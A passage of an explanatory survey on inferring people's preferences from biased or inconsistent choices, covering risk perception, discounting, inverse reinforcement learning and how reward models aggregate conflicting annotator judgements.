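Khaw, Li and Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), explain how someone could avoid favourable small bets while caring only about the average payout. They assume that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or loudness. Since the impression of any one amount is unreliable, the mind moves its estimate towards the amounts it usually encounters. The strength of this adjustment depends on

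b = variance of usual amounts / (variance of usual amounts + variance of the perceptual error)

where both variances are on a logarithmic scale. With perfect perception, b is 1. With b = 0.8, a prize twice as large as another seems, on average, only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large.

Suppose a client with b = 0.8 can have $10 for sure or toss a coin for $20. The average payouts are equal, but the prize seems only 1.74 times as large as the sure amount, and half of 1.74 is less than 1, so the client will usually take the $10. In general, a person becomes equally likely to choose either option when

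prize / sure amount = (1 / probability of winning)^(1/b)

For this client the ratio is 2^1.25, or about 2.378, so the prize has to reach $23.78 when the sure amount is $10 and $2,378 when it is $1,000. Because the required ratio stays the same as the stakes grow, the model does not imply the absurd refusals that Rabin derived from utility curvature.

The theory also predicts that people with blurrier perception will be more erratic and more cautious. At b = 0.6, the client would need a prize of $31.75 to give up the sure $10. If caution were just a preference, we would have no particular reason to expect more cautious people to choose more erratically.

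Some evidence suggests that people perceive the value of gambles imprecisely. Enke and Graeber used the large dataset from Peterson and colleagues, in which each person faced the same problem five times in a row. Across 948 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, people contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out (a correlation of 0.53). This shows that such gambles are harder to judge, but not that perceiving amounts imprecisely makes people cautious.

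The results of the riskless tasks challenge the theory. If people underestimated $30 relative to the sure amount, they should also undervalue a certain payment of 0.8 × $30. Participants who understood those tasks hardly undervalued it. The theory could still hold if people use exact arithmetic when there is one right answer and rely on impressions when they gamble. The reported difference in how often people made calculations fits this explanation, though it was not a direct test.

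In this model, people make the best choice they can with the impressions they have. Enke and Graeber similarly suggest that many anomalies come from imperfect information rather than from mistakes or unusual preferences. They imagine two people who have constant relative risk aversion with parameter ρ. One knows their own ρ but can't work out which option it favours, so an assistant that learned ρ could choose better for them. The other is unsure of their ρ, and an assistant with the same incomplete knowledge could not choose better, however well it calculated.

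### Reproduce the pattern or correct it

A learner that only predicts a client's next choice should reproduce the pattern whatever causes it, but one that chooses for the client needs to identify the cause. Suppose a client has put a price of $4.50 on a ticket with a 10% chance of paying $25, and a seller now offers it for $4.

| Reason for the client's price | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
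| The client enjoys long shots | Buy the ticket |
| The client used a shortcut and cares only about the average payout | Refuse, since the ticket is worth $2.50 |
| The client answered at random | Ignore the price and look for better evidence |
| The client is unsure how much they like long shots | Help the client think it through before acting |

Oprea warns that mistakes in mirrors don't measure the size of mistakes in lotteries, since the two may not be equally difficult. The assistant therefore can't reliably measure a client's errors with mirrors and subtract them. If the client priced the mirror of this ticket at $3.50, the assistant would treat $1 of the $2 overpayment as error and the other $1 as a taste for risk, but that split could be wrong. Subtraction would be even less accurate if the client mistook the mirror for a lottery. The client would then price both at $4.50, and the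 assistant would treat the full $2 as error and miss a real taste for risk.

A more direct approach is to tell the client that the ticket pays $2.50 on average and ask again. If the client lowers their price to $2.50, they were probably using a poor shortcut. If they understand the figure and still want the ticket at $4, the assistant has a reason to buy it. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to label a sound choice a mistake than to miss a real one, because the label can be used to justify overruling people. By that standard, an assistant should leave a client's caution about gambles alone unless it has evidence about that client's own reasoning. Developers still have to choose who decides what counts as a mistake.

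## Can an algorithm tell a person's preferences from their biases?

An assistant can ask its client to think again about one lottery ticket, but it can't do that for every purchase, investment and skipped workout in the client's past. To learn from those choices, it has to work out how much of each one comes from what the client wants and how much comes from bias. The choices alone don't contain that information, so the result depends on the assumptions built into the algorithm.

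### One set of choices, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward function, which scores the person's actions, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions. The planner, also called a behavioural model, contains all the person's biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an algorithm knows what a person would do in every situation, every possible reward function still fits that behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the person's behaviour regardless of that function.

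Less contrived planners cause the same trouble. Suppose a client can have $100 or $50 and takes the $100. Perhaps the client likes money and picks the best option. But a client who hates money and always picks the option they like least would also take the $100. The same trick works for people with any mixture of biases. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function R as if it were −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

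−p(−R) = p(R)

The person and their exact opposite therefore behave identically in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them. An assistant that chose the wrong one would work against its client in everything it did.

In cases like this, scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs to any such program turns it into one for a person with the opposite preferences who behaves the same way, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

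Some wrong explanations of the client's behaviour are probably simpler than the right one. One is that the client wants nothing and acts purely from habit, and another is that the client wants exactly what they do at every moment. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any complete explanation must be able to generate. A realistic explanation must also include the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine.

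The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. They also argue informally that the right explanation is complex. The opposite person is the more robust example because it relies only on the restriction on languages.

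Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their proof applies to people as much as to machines, yet we constantly judge each other's wishes and weaknesses and often agree, so we must use such assumptions too.

Every working algorithm makes some assumption of this kind. Under Boltzmann rationality, for instance, people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't, which rules out the client who hates money. But it doesn't rule out that the client wanted everything they did, and an assistant that accepted this would keep buying lottery tickets for a client who had misjudged them. To avoid that, developers have to specify which biases people have. Researchers have worked out how much ambiguity remains even then for delay and risk.

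### Three ways to handle a change of mind

The gym-goer in the opening example, whose discount weights are 1/(1+t), values the whole plan at +1 before buying a membership but values the rest of it at −1 afterwards. The gym-goer's response to this conflict depends on how they plan, and Skalse and Abate define three types of planner.

| Type | How the person plans | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
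| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it | Buys a membership and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new best plan at each step, without expecting to change it | Buys a membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts their own later choices and allows for them | Goes home without buying |

All three people have the same rewards and the same discount function. An observer who sees the sophisticated one walk past the gym might conclude that this person doesn't care about fitness, when in fact they would like to exercise but know they won't. All three would behave identically if they discounted exponentially, so IRL models that make this standard assumption can't distinguish them.

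Even an algorithm that knows the client's type and discount function may be unable to recover the rewards. Suppose the client is naive and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with α = 1. The table compares this client with one who likes being a member but mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
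| Reward one period later | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that a member exercises | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The two clients behave identically, including how often they waver. An assistant correcting for their impatience should send the first to the gym and leave the second at home, but it could not determine which client it had even after observing a million visits to this gym.

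Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover all three types of planner, in environments that are certain to end after a limited number of steps. For any reward function and almost any such environment in which the person's actions affect what happens next, there is a second reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential rate gives the next period the same weight as the person does. Two discount functions that agree about the next period but differ at longer delays can also cause the problem, though only in some environments.

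The ambiguity is harmless if a developer only uses the algorithm to predict what the client will do at the same gym, because both reward functions give the same prediction. It matters when the developer uses the algorithm to infer what the client would choose with a different discount function, which is necessary to correct for present bias. People often discount hyperbolically, at least for rewards other than money, so developers can't dismiss this as a special case.

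### When caution looks like indecision

A similar problem arises with risk, but it comes from the noise in the model. Economists call the Boltzmann rule the logit model and have long used it to estimate risk aversion. Suppose a client can choose between $40 for sure and a 50-50 chance of $100 or $10. The client has constant relative risk aversion with parameter ρ, and α is 1.

If ρ is 1, the client values the gamble at $31.62, and the model predicts that they will take the sure $40 about 56% of the time. If ρ is 3, the client is very cautious and values the gamble at only $14.07, so the $40 should be an easy choice. Yet the model predicts that they will take it only 50.1% of the time, which is almost chance.

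This happens because the rule depends on the size of the difference in utility. At ρ = 1, the $40 has a utility of 3.689 and the gamble 3.454, a difference of 0.235. At ρ = 3, every amount from $10 upwards has a utility between −0.005 and 0, so the difference is only about 0.002. The scale of utility doesn't affect which option is better, but it greatly changes how often the model predicts that someone will choose it. Even counting the money in cents changes the predictions, because at ρ = 2 it makes the difference in utility a hundred times smaller.

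Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that the problem is widespread. They consider pairs of gambles in which people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. With either of the usual utility curves, every such pair has a level of risk aversion above which the model assigns more risk-averse people a higher probability of choosing the riskier gamble. Raising the payoffs eventually lowers this threshold to the level of risk aversion at which a person is indifferent between the two gambles.

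The same data can therefore fit two very different people. If a client takes the $40 in 52% of choices, ρ could be about 0.67, making the gamble worth $39 to them, or about 1.6, making it worth $22. The model also can't describe strong caution. With α fixed at 1, the predicted probability of taking the $40 peaks at 56%, when ρ is about 0.92. No value of ρ fits a client who takes it nine times in ten, and an algorithm that looks for the best fit will return about 0.92 however cautious the client is.

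Estimates from real choices show the expected bias. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment with 253 participants and estimated an average ρ of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with an alternative that avoids the problem. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The same flaw exists in principle for time preferences, but it matters much less because it mostly affects extreme levels of impatience. The two models gave discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26.

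Their alternative, the random parameter model, treats the preference itself as noisy. On each occasion, the client acts on a value of ρ drawn at random around their usual one, and takes the $40 whenever the drawn value is above 0.64, where the two options are equally good. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) have since developed a related model, random discounted expected utility, for people who differ in both risk and time preferences.

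A third possibility is to apply the logit rule to certainty equivalents, which puts the noise in money. The table gives the probability of taking the $40 under each assumption, with a noise scale of 1 for utility, 1 for ρ, and $10 for money.

| ρ | Value of the gamble | Noise in utility | Noise in ρ | Noise in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $43.31 | 37% | 47% | 42% |
| 1 | $31.62 | 56% | 59% | 70% |
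| 2 | $18.18 | 51% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | $14.07 | 50.1% | 91% | 93% |

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the standard model but think it goes too far. Apesteguia and Ballester want a model to make more cautious people more likely to choose the safer gamble in every suitable pair. Keffert and Schweizer reply that in some pairs, very cautious people are close to indifferent. Suppose one gamble pays $10 or $100 with equal chances, and the other replaces the $100 with an equal chance of $50 or $150. Someone with a ρ of 1 values the first gamble about $2.20 more than the second. Someone with a ρ of 3 cares so much about the risk of getting only $10, which is the same in both, that the difference is only 8 cents. Near-random choices would be reasonable for this person, and the problem is the question, which can't separate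 moderate from extreme caution.

Keffert and Schweizer also found that much of the error comes from assuming that everyone is equally noisy. When they fitted the standard model to individual participants in the same experiment with one common noise level, the estimates of ρ fell in a narrow range. When they estimated each person's noise as well, most results agreed with those of the alternative models. An algorithm that has many choices from each client can therefore keep the standard model if it doesn't fix α in advance. Expressing the noise in money works well for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, but with constant relative risk aversion it can still go wrong when both options are risky. Economists are still working on how to estimate such models robustly and which questions to ask, as in Conte and Hey's *REDRUM* (2026).

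### Inferring preferences and biases together

An algorithm doesn't have to know a client's biases in advance if it knows what kinds of bias to look for. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gave an early demonstration, inferring preferences and biases together for characters who walk around a small grid looking for lunch. The program describes each character by how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or time consistent. It starts by treating the possible values of each feature as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities based on where the character goes.

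In one case, a character sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. A noisy but unbiased lover of doughnuts would probably have gone to another branch closer to the start. The program infers that the character is either extremely noisy or naive. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but only slightly more, since they gave in.

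In one case, the character goes out three times, eating doughnuts twice and reaching the cafe once by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. The program assigns a 59% probability to the character preferring the cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the character prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The 59% figure would be higher if the program assigned a lower probability to very noisy behaviour before observing any choices.

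Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% thought the character preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split and gives little support to the program's answer. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the character's past or beliefs more often explained a single outing by ordinary preferences or false beliefs than by temptation. The program also ranked those explanations higher, which suggests that it handles ambiguity much as people do. But agreement with people shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

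A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. In one test, an algorithm had to infer which of four reward functions a simulated driver had from how the driver behaved. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had, so the algorithm did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The algorithm was given the three-step drivers' planning horizon, and it typically assigned their true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

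Noise can help for the same reason. A perfectly rational client will always take $40 over the gamble, whether they value the gamble at $39 or $14. A client who is noisy in money, as in the last column of the table, will take the $40 about 52% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second, so an algorithm can infer how strong the preference is from how often they mistakenly choose the gamble.

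Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bias in small artificial environments. Seven of them, including hyperbolic discounting, could make behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect rationality would, but only at certain strengths, and many settings made inference harder. The eighth, modelled on prospect theory, never helped. The result is therefore more encouraging for learning from impatient people than from loss-averse ones.

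The benefit depends on having the right model. When the algorithm treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. An algorithm that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed only noise. So for the client who walks past the gym, allowing for sophisticated planning may matter more than measuring k exactly.

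Developers could also try to learn the behavioural model from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model and the rewards in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that no behavioural model will ever be completely accurate, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that it often does. But in the gamble for $100 or $10, moving the noise from money to utility was enough to make a very cautious client look undecided.

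### Assumptions and data that settle the question

The two gym clients differ in whether they like having a membership for its own sake. If the algorithm can assume that a membership is worth nothing beyond access to the gym, and costs 1 unit, the ambiguity disappears. Write x for the reward for exercising and y for the later benefit. Buying 73% of the time means that the whole plan is worth 1, and exercising 27% of the time means that the rest of it is worth −1 to a member:

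−1 + x/2 + y/3 = 1 and x + y/2 = −1

The only solution is x = −16 and y = 30. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is plausible for gyms, but some people enjoy belonging to a club they never visit.

New situations can also distinguish the two clients, without that assumption. Suppose a second gym has a programme whose benefits arrive two periods after exercising instead of one. Once they are members, the first client values exercising there at −16 + 30/3 = −6 and will do it about once in 400 opportunities. The second client still values it at −1 and will do it 27% of the time. Data from the second gym can therefore tell the clients apart, which no amount of data from the first gym could do. For people who discount exponentially at a known rate, earlier work has similarly proved that observing the same person in two different environments is enough to identify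 their rewards under suitable conditions. But new environments help only if the algorithm already has a behavioural model, because each client's exact opposite would behave identically to them in the second gym too.

For risk, the algorithm can vary the sure amount. The three noise models give different predictions for how often the client takes $40, but they all predict an even split when the sure amount equals the client's certainty equivalent. If the client switches at around $14, the algorithm can infer that ρ is about 3 without identifying the source of the noise. This still assumes that the noise doesn't favour one option, and the estimate applies only to the elicitation method used, since certainty equivalents vary between methods.

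Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study a problem similar to the pension assistant's. An automated adviser observes how a client spends and invests, and tries to infer their utility and discount functions together. They prove that, under certain conditions, both functions are identifiable apart from an arbitrary scale and zero point, even if the client doesn't discount exponentially. The adviser has to know the market's returns and volatility, and what the client would do at every date and level of wealth, but a real account shows only what the client did at one level of wealth on each date.

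The simplest case in their paper shows how the inference works. If the client cares only about final wealth and has constant relative risk aversion, then

ρ = expected extra return on shares / (variance of that return × share of wealth invested in them)

Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 20%, so the variance is 0.04. A client who keeps half their money in shares has a ρ of 0.05 / (0.04 × 0.5) = 2.5. But if the client expects an extra return of only 3 points, the same portfolio implies a ρ of 1.5. The accuracy of the adviser's estimate therefore depends on how well it knows the client's beliefs, so it should ask about them or rely on choices with known odds.

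Cao and colleagues also assume the client makes the best possible decisions and keeps to the discount weights they had at the start, like the resolute gym-goer. A naive saver who makes a new plan every year would break this assumption. To estimate preferences from data, Cao and colleagues use a simpler model with exponential discounting, which they test on two numerical examples. The theorem is a reason to record both spending and investment, which together carry information about risk and delay, but it isn't yet a method for ordinary savers.

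Riskless tasks like Oprea's also provide information about the planner, because the experimenter knows the right answer. But an algorithm can use people's mistakes on these tasks to interpret risky choices only if people make the same mistakes when they gamble, which is still disputed.

An assistant can sometimes act well without knowing whether a choice reflects a preference or a bias. If we ignore discounting, both gym clients should buy the membership, so the assistant can recommend it without knowing which client it is helping. The two explanations have different implications only for going to the gym, so the assistant should ask what the client hopes to get from exercise before it books a trainer.

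## What do reward models learn from inconsistent human judgements?

Many combinations of preference and bias can explain the same person's choices, as the two gym clients showed. Reward modelling has the same ambiguity and less information to resolve it, because developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators without recording what influenced each judgement. Training then combines these judgements into one score per response, regardless of why they differ.

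### One score for conflicting answers

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 80% of the time under one wording of the instructions and 30% of the time under another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score should be 1.39 higher than B's under the first wording and 0.85 lower under the second. If half the comparisons come from each wording, A wins 55% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A 0.20 higher than B.

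This makes A and B look almost equally good, although annotators had a clear favourite under each wording. The result depends on how many annotators saw each version. If only 30% saw the first wording, A would win 45% of the comparisons, and the model would put B ahead by 0.20. More data makes the problem harder to notice. With an even mix, the margin of error on the gap falls from about 0.39 after 100 comparisons to about 0.04 after 10,000, so the developer becomes more confident in a figure that doesn't describe how people answer under either wording.

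Giving each response a single score can also hide a contradiction completely. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, so matching all three rates would require A to score 2.54 more than itself. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split in every comparison. The reward model would be the same if people had chosen by tossing a coin. If the developer collects four times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, and predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs.

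Pooling people's judgements can even create an inconsistency that no individual has. For example, two savers who discount exponentially, one at 0.9^t and the other at 0.5^t, are both time consistent, but the average of their discount weights is not. The table shows this average for a delayed reward.

| Delay in periods | Patient saver | Impatient saver | Average | Fall over the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
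| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 19% |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 | 10% |

The average falls more slowly at long delays because the impatient saver's weight is then close to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the patient saver. The average of the two savers therefore looks like the discount curve of one hyperbolic discounter.

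Comparisons can give the same false impression if people choose noisily. Suppose each saver chooses between $100 and $130 one period later by the Boltzmann rule, with linear utility and α = 0.05. When the $100 is available immediately, they take it 58% of the time on average. When both payments come ten periods later, they take the $100 46% of the time. An assistant trained on the pooled choices might lock up both savers' money to protect them from a present bias that neither has.

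### Counting votes without weighing them

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a passing mistake or the day of the week. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose a response over the alternatives. If three responses form a cycle in which each wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, all three tie.

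The Borda count is a voting rule that can fail to reflect how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that including the information lowers utility by one unit for the 80% of users who are well-off and raises it by ten units for the 20% who are poorer. Including it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. If the poorer students gained only two units, including it would change average utility by −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No algorithm could distinguish the two cases using only comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general.

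They also identify a case in which pooling works. If hidden context adds an independent random error to the value of every response, and the errors all follow the same distribution, the reward model will usually rank responses by their average utility. The fixed-parameter view makes a similar assumption about noise. The condition fails if the wording favours one response over another.

Reward models appear to represent some people better than others, though the evidence doesn't show that the voting rule is the cause. Yang compared seven open reward models with opinion surveys and found that the models tended to match the same demographic groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective did not remove the differences.

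### Are the answers preferences at all?

Even a perfect voting rule would be of little use if the votes didn't express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which a person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions, with scores at least 15 points apart.

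| Kind of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A polite reply to a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
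| Measurement artefact: the annotator misreads the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, but not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts don't show how common each kind is among all answers, because the team classified only inconsistent ones. The labels also rest on the researchers' reading of the content, since they couldn't observe what annotators were thinking and so couldn't distinguish the lack of a stable preference from careless clicking. They called an answer a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category.

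The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain too. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) had conflicting scores, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs did. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical responses, so in many of the others the annotator may have liked one response more.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

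Such swings distort a reward model only if they don't cancel out across annotators. They did cancel out for two of the three pairs, where average ratings differed by about one point or less. For the reactor prompts, the average was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, so a model trained on these ratings would learn the effect of the wording. In four further pairs, the team judged one prompt to be more harmful, but annotators rated the milder one at least 15 points higher in 8% of comparisons. These rates may not apply to other prompts, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher classified them all.

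Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of annotators gave average ratings over 13 points higher than the less consistent half. They describe this gap as the effect of removing highly inconsistent annotators, but if the halves are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points. They also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. In an appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when all panel members come from the more consistent half and 11 when they all come from the less consistent half, so some verdicts change whichever half a developer removes.

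This analysis measures inconsistency by how much an annotator's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of the same annotator's ratings. It does not compare repeated answers. An annotator who rates every question about drugs 90 and every question about privacy 10 therefore counts as more consistent than one who separates mild questions about drugs from dangerous ones. Filtering by this measure could remove people who make careful distinctions, and such people may partly account for the finding that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. The reworded prompts are better evidence of unstable judgement.

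Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator or item, wouldn't be enough to handle the inconsistency. A meaningless answer and one that depends on the wording need different treatment, which a single noise distribution can't provide. The conflicts persist among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention isn't the only cause. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between annotators, so developers can't easily screen for it when recruiting. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model.

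Measuring how stable annotators' answers are can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. At 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a project with 10,000 ratings. Developers can also reword items, swap the order of responses, and ask several questions about the same value. But none of these tests would show that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, since both can answer consistently.

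### Training on a model of human biases

One family of repairs changes the training objective to reflect how people judge outcomes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based theirs on prospect theory. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, trains a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. It assigns each rated response a value:

value = λ_up × σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs-up

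value = λ_down × σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs-down

Here r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that response since training began, and z is a reference point based on the average change across its responses. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β controls how quickly it levels off. Training adjusts the chatbot to raise the total value. The λ weights can make dislikes count more than likes, as loss aversion would suggest.

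By default, though, both weights are 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists that default. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training generally worked best when likes had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of dislikes, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for money gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. For tasks such as preventing toxic responses, *KTO* recommends considering giving dislikes more total weight than likes. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out probability weighting, because people don't see the full range of responses a chatbot could give. They admit that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

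KTO nevertheless performed well. In one test, a chatbot trained with it solved 53.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data. KTO may have done well partly because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so examples there have little influence on training. One such example is a thumbs-up for a response that the chatbot has become very unlikely to give. That rating may be a mistake, but it could also be a sound judgement that is hard to learn.

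Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's default setting favours the majority when annotators contradict each other, which DPO doesn't always do. In the example with two wordings, A won 55% of the pooled comparisons. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. If the chatbot was ten times as likely to give B as A before training, it will still give B more often afterwards. KTO's update pushes it towards A. But A has this majority only because half the annotators saw each wording, so KTO would track the mix of wordings more closely without getting any closer to a preference.

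*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) brought back the probability distortions. It argues that training a chatbot on its own fresh responses works well partly because this mimics how people perceive probabilities. The researchers built similar distortions into DPO, KTO and another method, and found that training on existing data could then match training on fresh responses while running up to six times faster. But better performance doesn't show that annotators hold the preferences prospect theory describes.

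A developer can also predict annotators' choices better without any theory of preference. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also gave reward models each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' scores for identifying the response annotators had chosen rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Annotators may value some of these features and merely be swayed by others, and accuracy alone doesn't show which are which.

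### Keeping the disagreement

Other repairs try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wide range warns the developer that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

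The team tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers combined the data without labelling which criterion each annotator had used. The method had therefore detected that information was missing. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into causing harm, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a second version of the distributional model when the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range of estimated scores. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

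The range describes the answers better, but it doesn't show why they vary. People with opposing values, one person who keeps changing their mind and a group of careless annotators can all produce a wide range. Comparing a single pair of responses also can't separate the gap between their mean scores from the spread. A 55% win rate fits a gap of 0.126 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 1.26 with a spread of 10. Comparisons with other responses can help separate the two if the scores follow bell curves and vary independently, but the same wording or annotator often affects both responses.

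*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the example with two wordings, functions with 55% of the weight would score A higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close to calibration for any population, and their trained sets matched annotators' answers better than the best possible single reward function. A developer could use such a set to show users a range of responses or let them choose the one that suits them.

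This method assumes that each annotator has a definite preference between any two responses to a given prompt. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true mix of preferences without knowing who gave which answer, because infinitely many mixes produce the same shares. For example, if half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, or if everyone answers at random. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the group in the second.

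The assumption does rule out some patterns. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so a group of consistent people can't produce a cycle in which every response beats the next more than two-thirds of the time. If each response beats the next 65% of the time, everyone in the group could still have consistent preferences. At 70%, some of them must be inconsistent, provided that the same population judged all three pairs and the excess isn't due to chance. A developer can run this check before deciding whether to treat disagreement as a difference in values.

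### Finding the causes of disagreement

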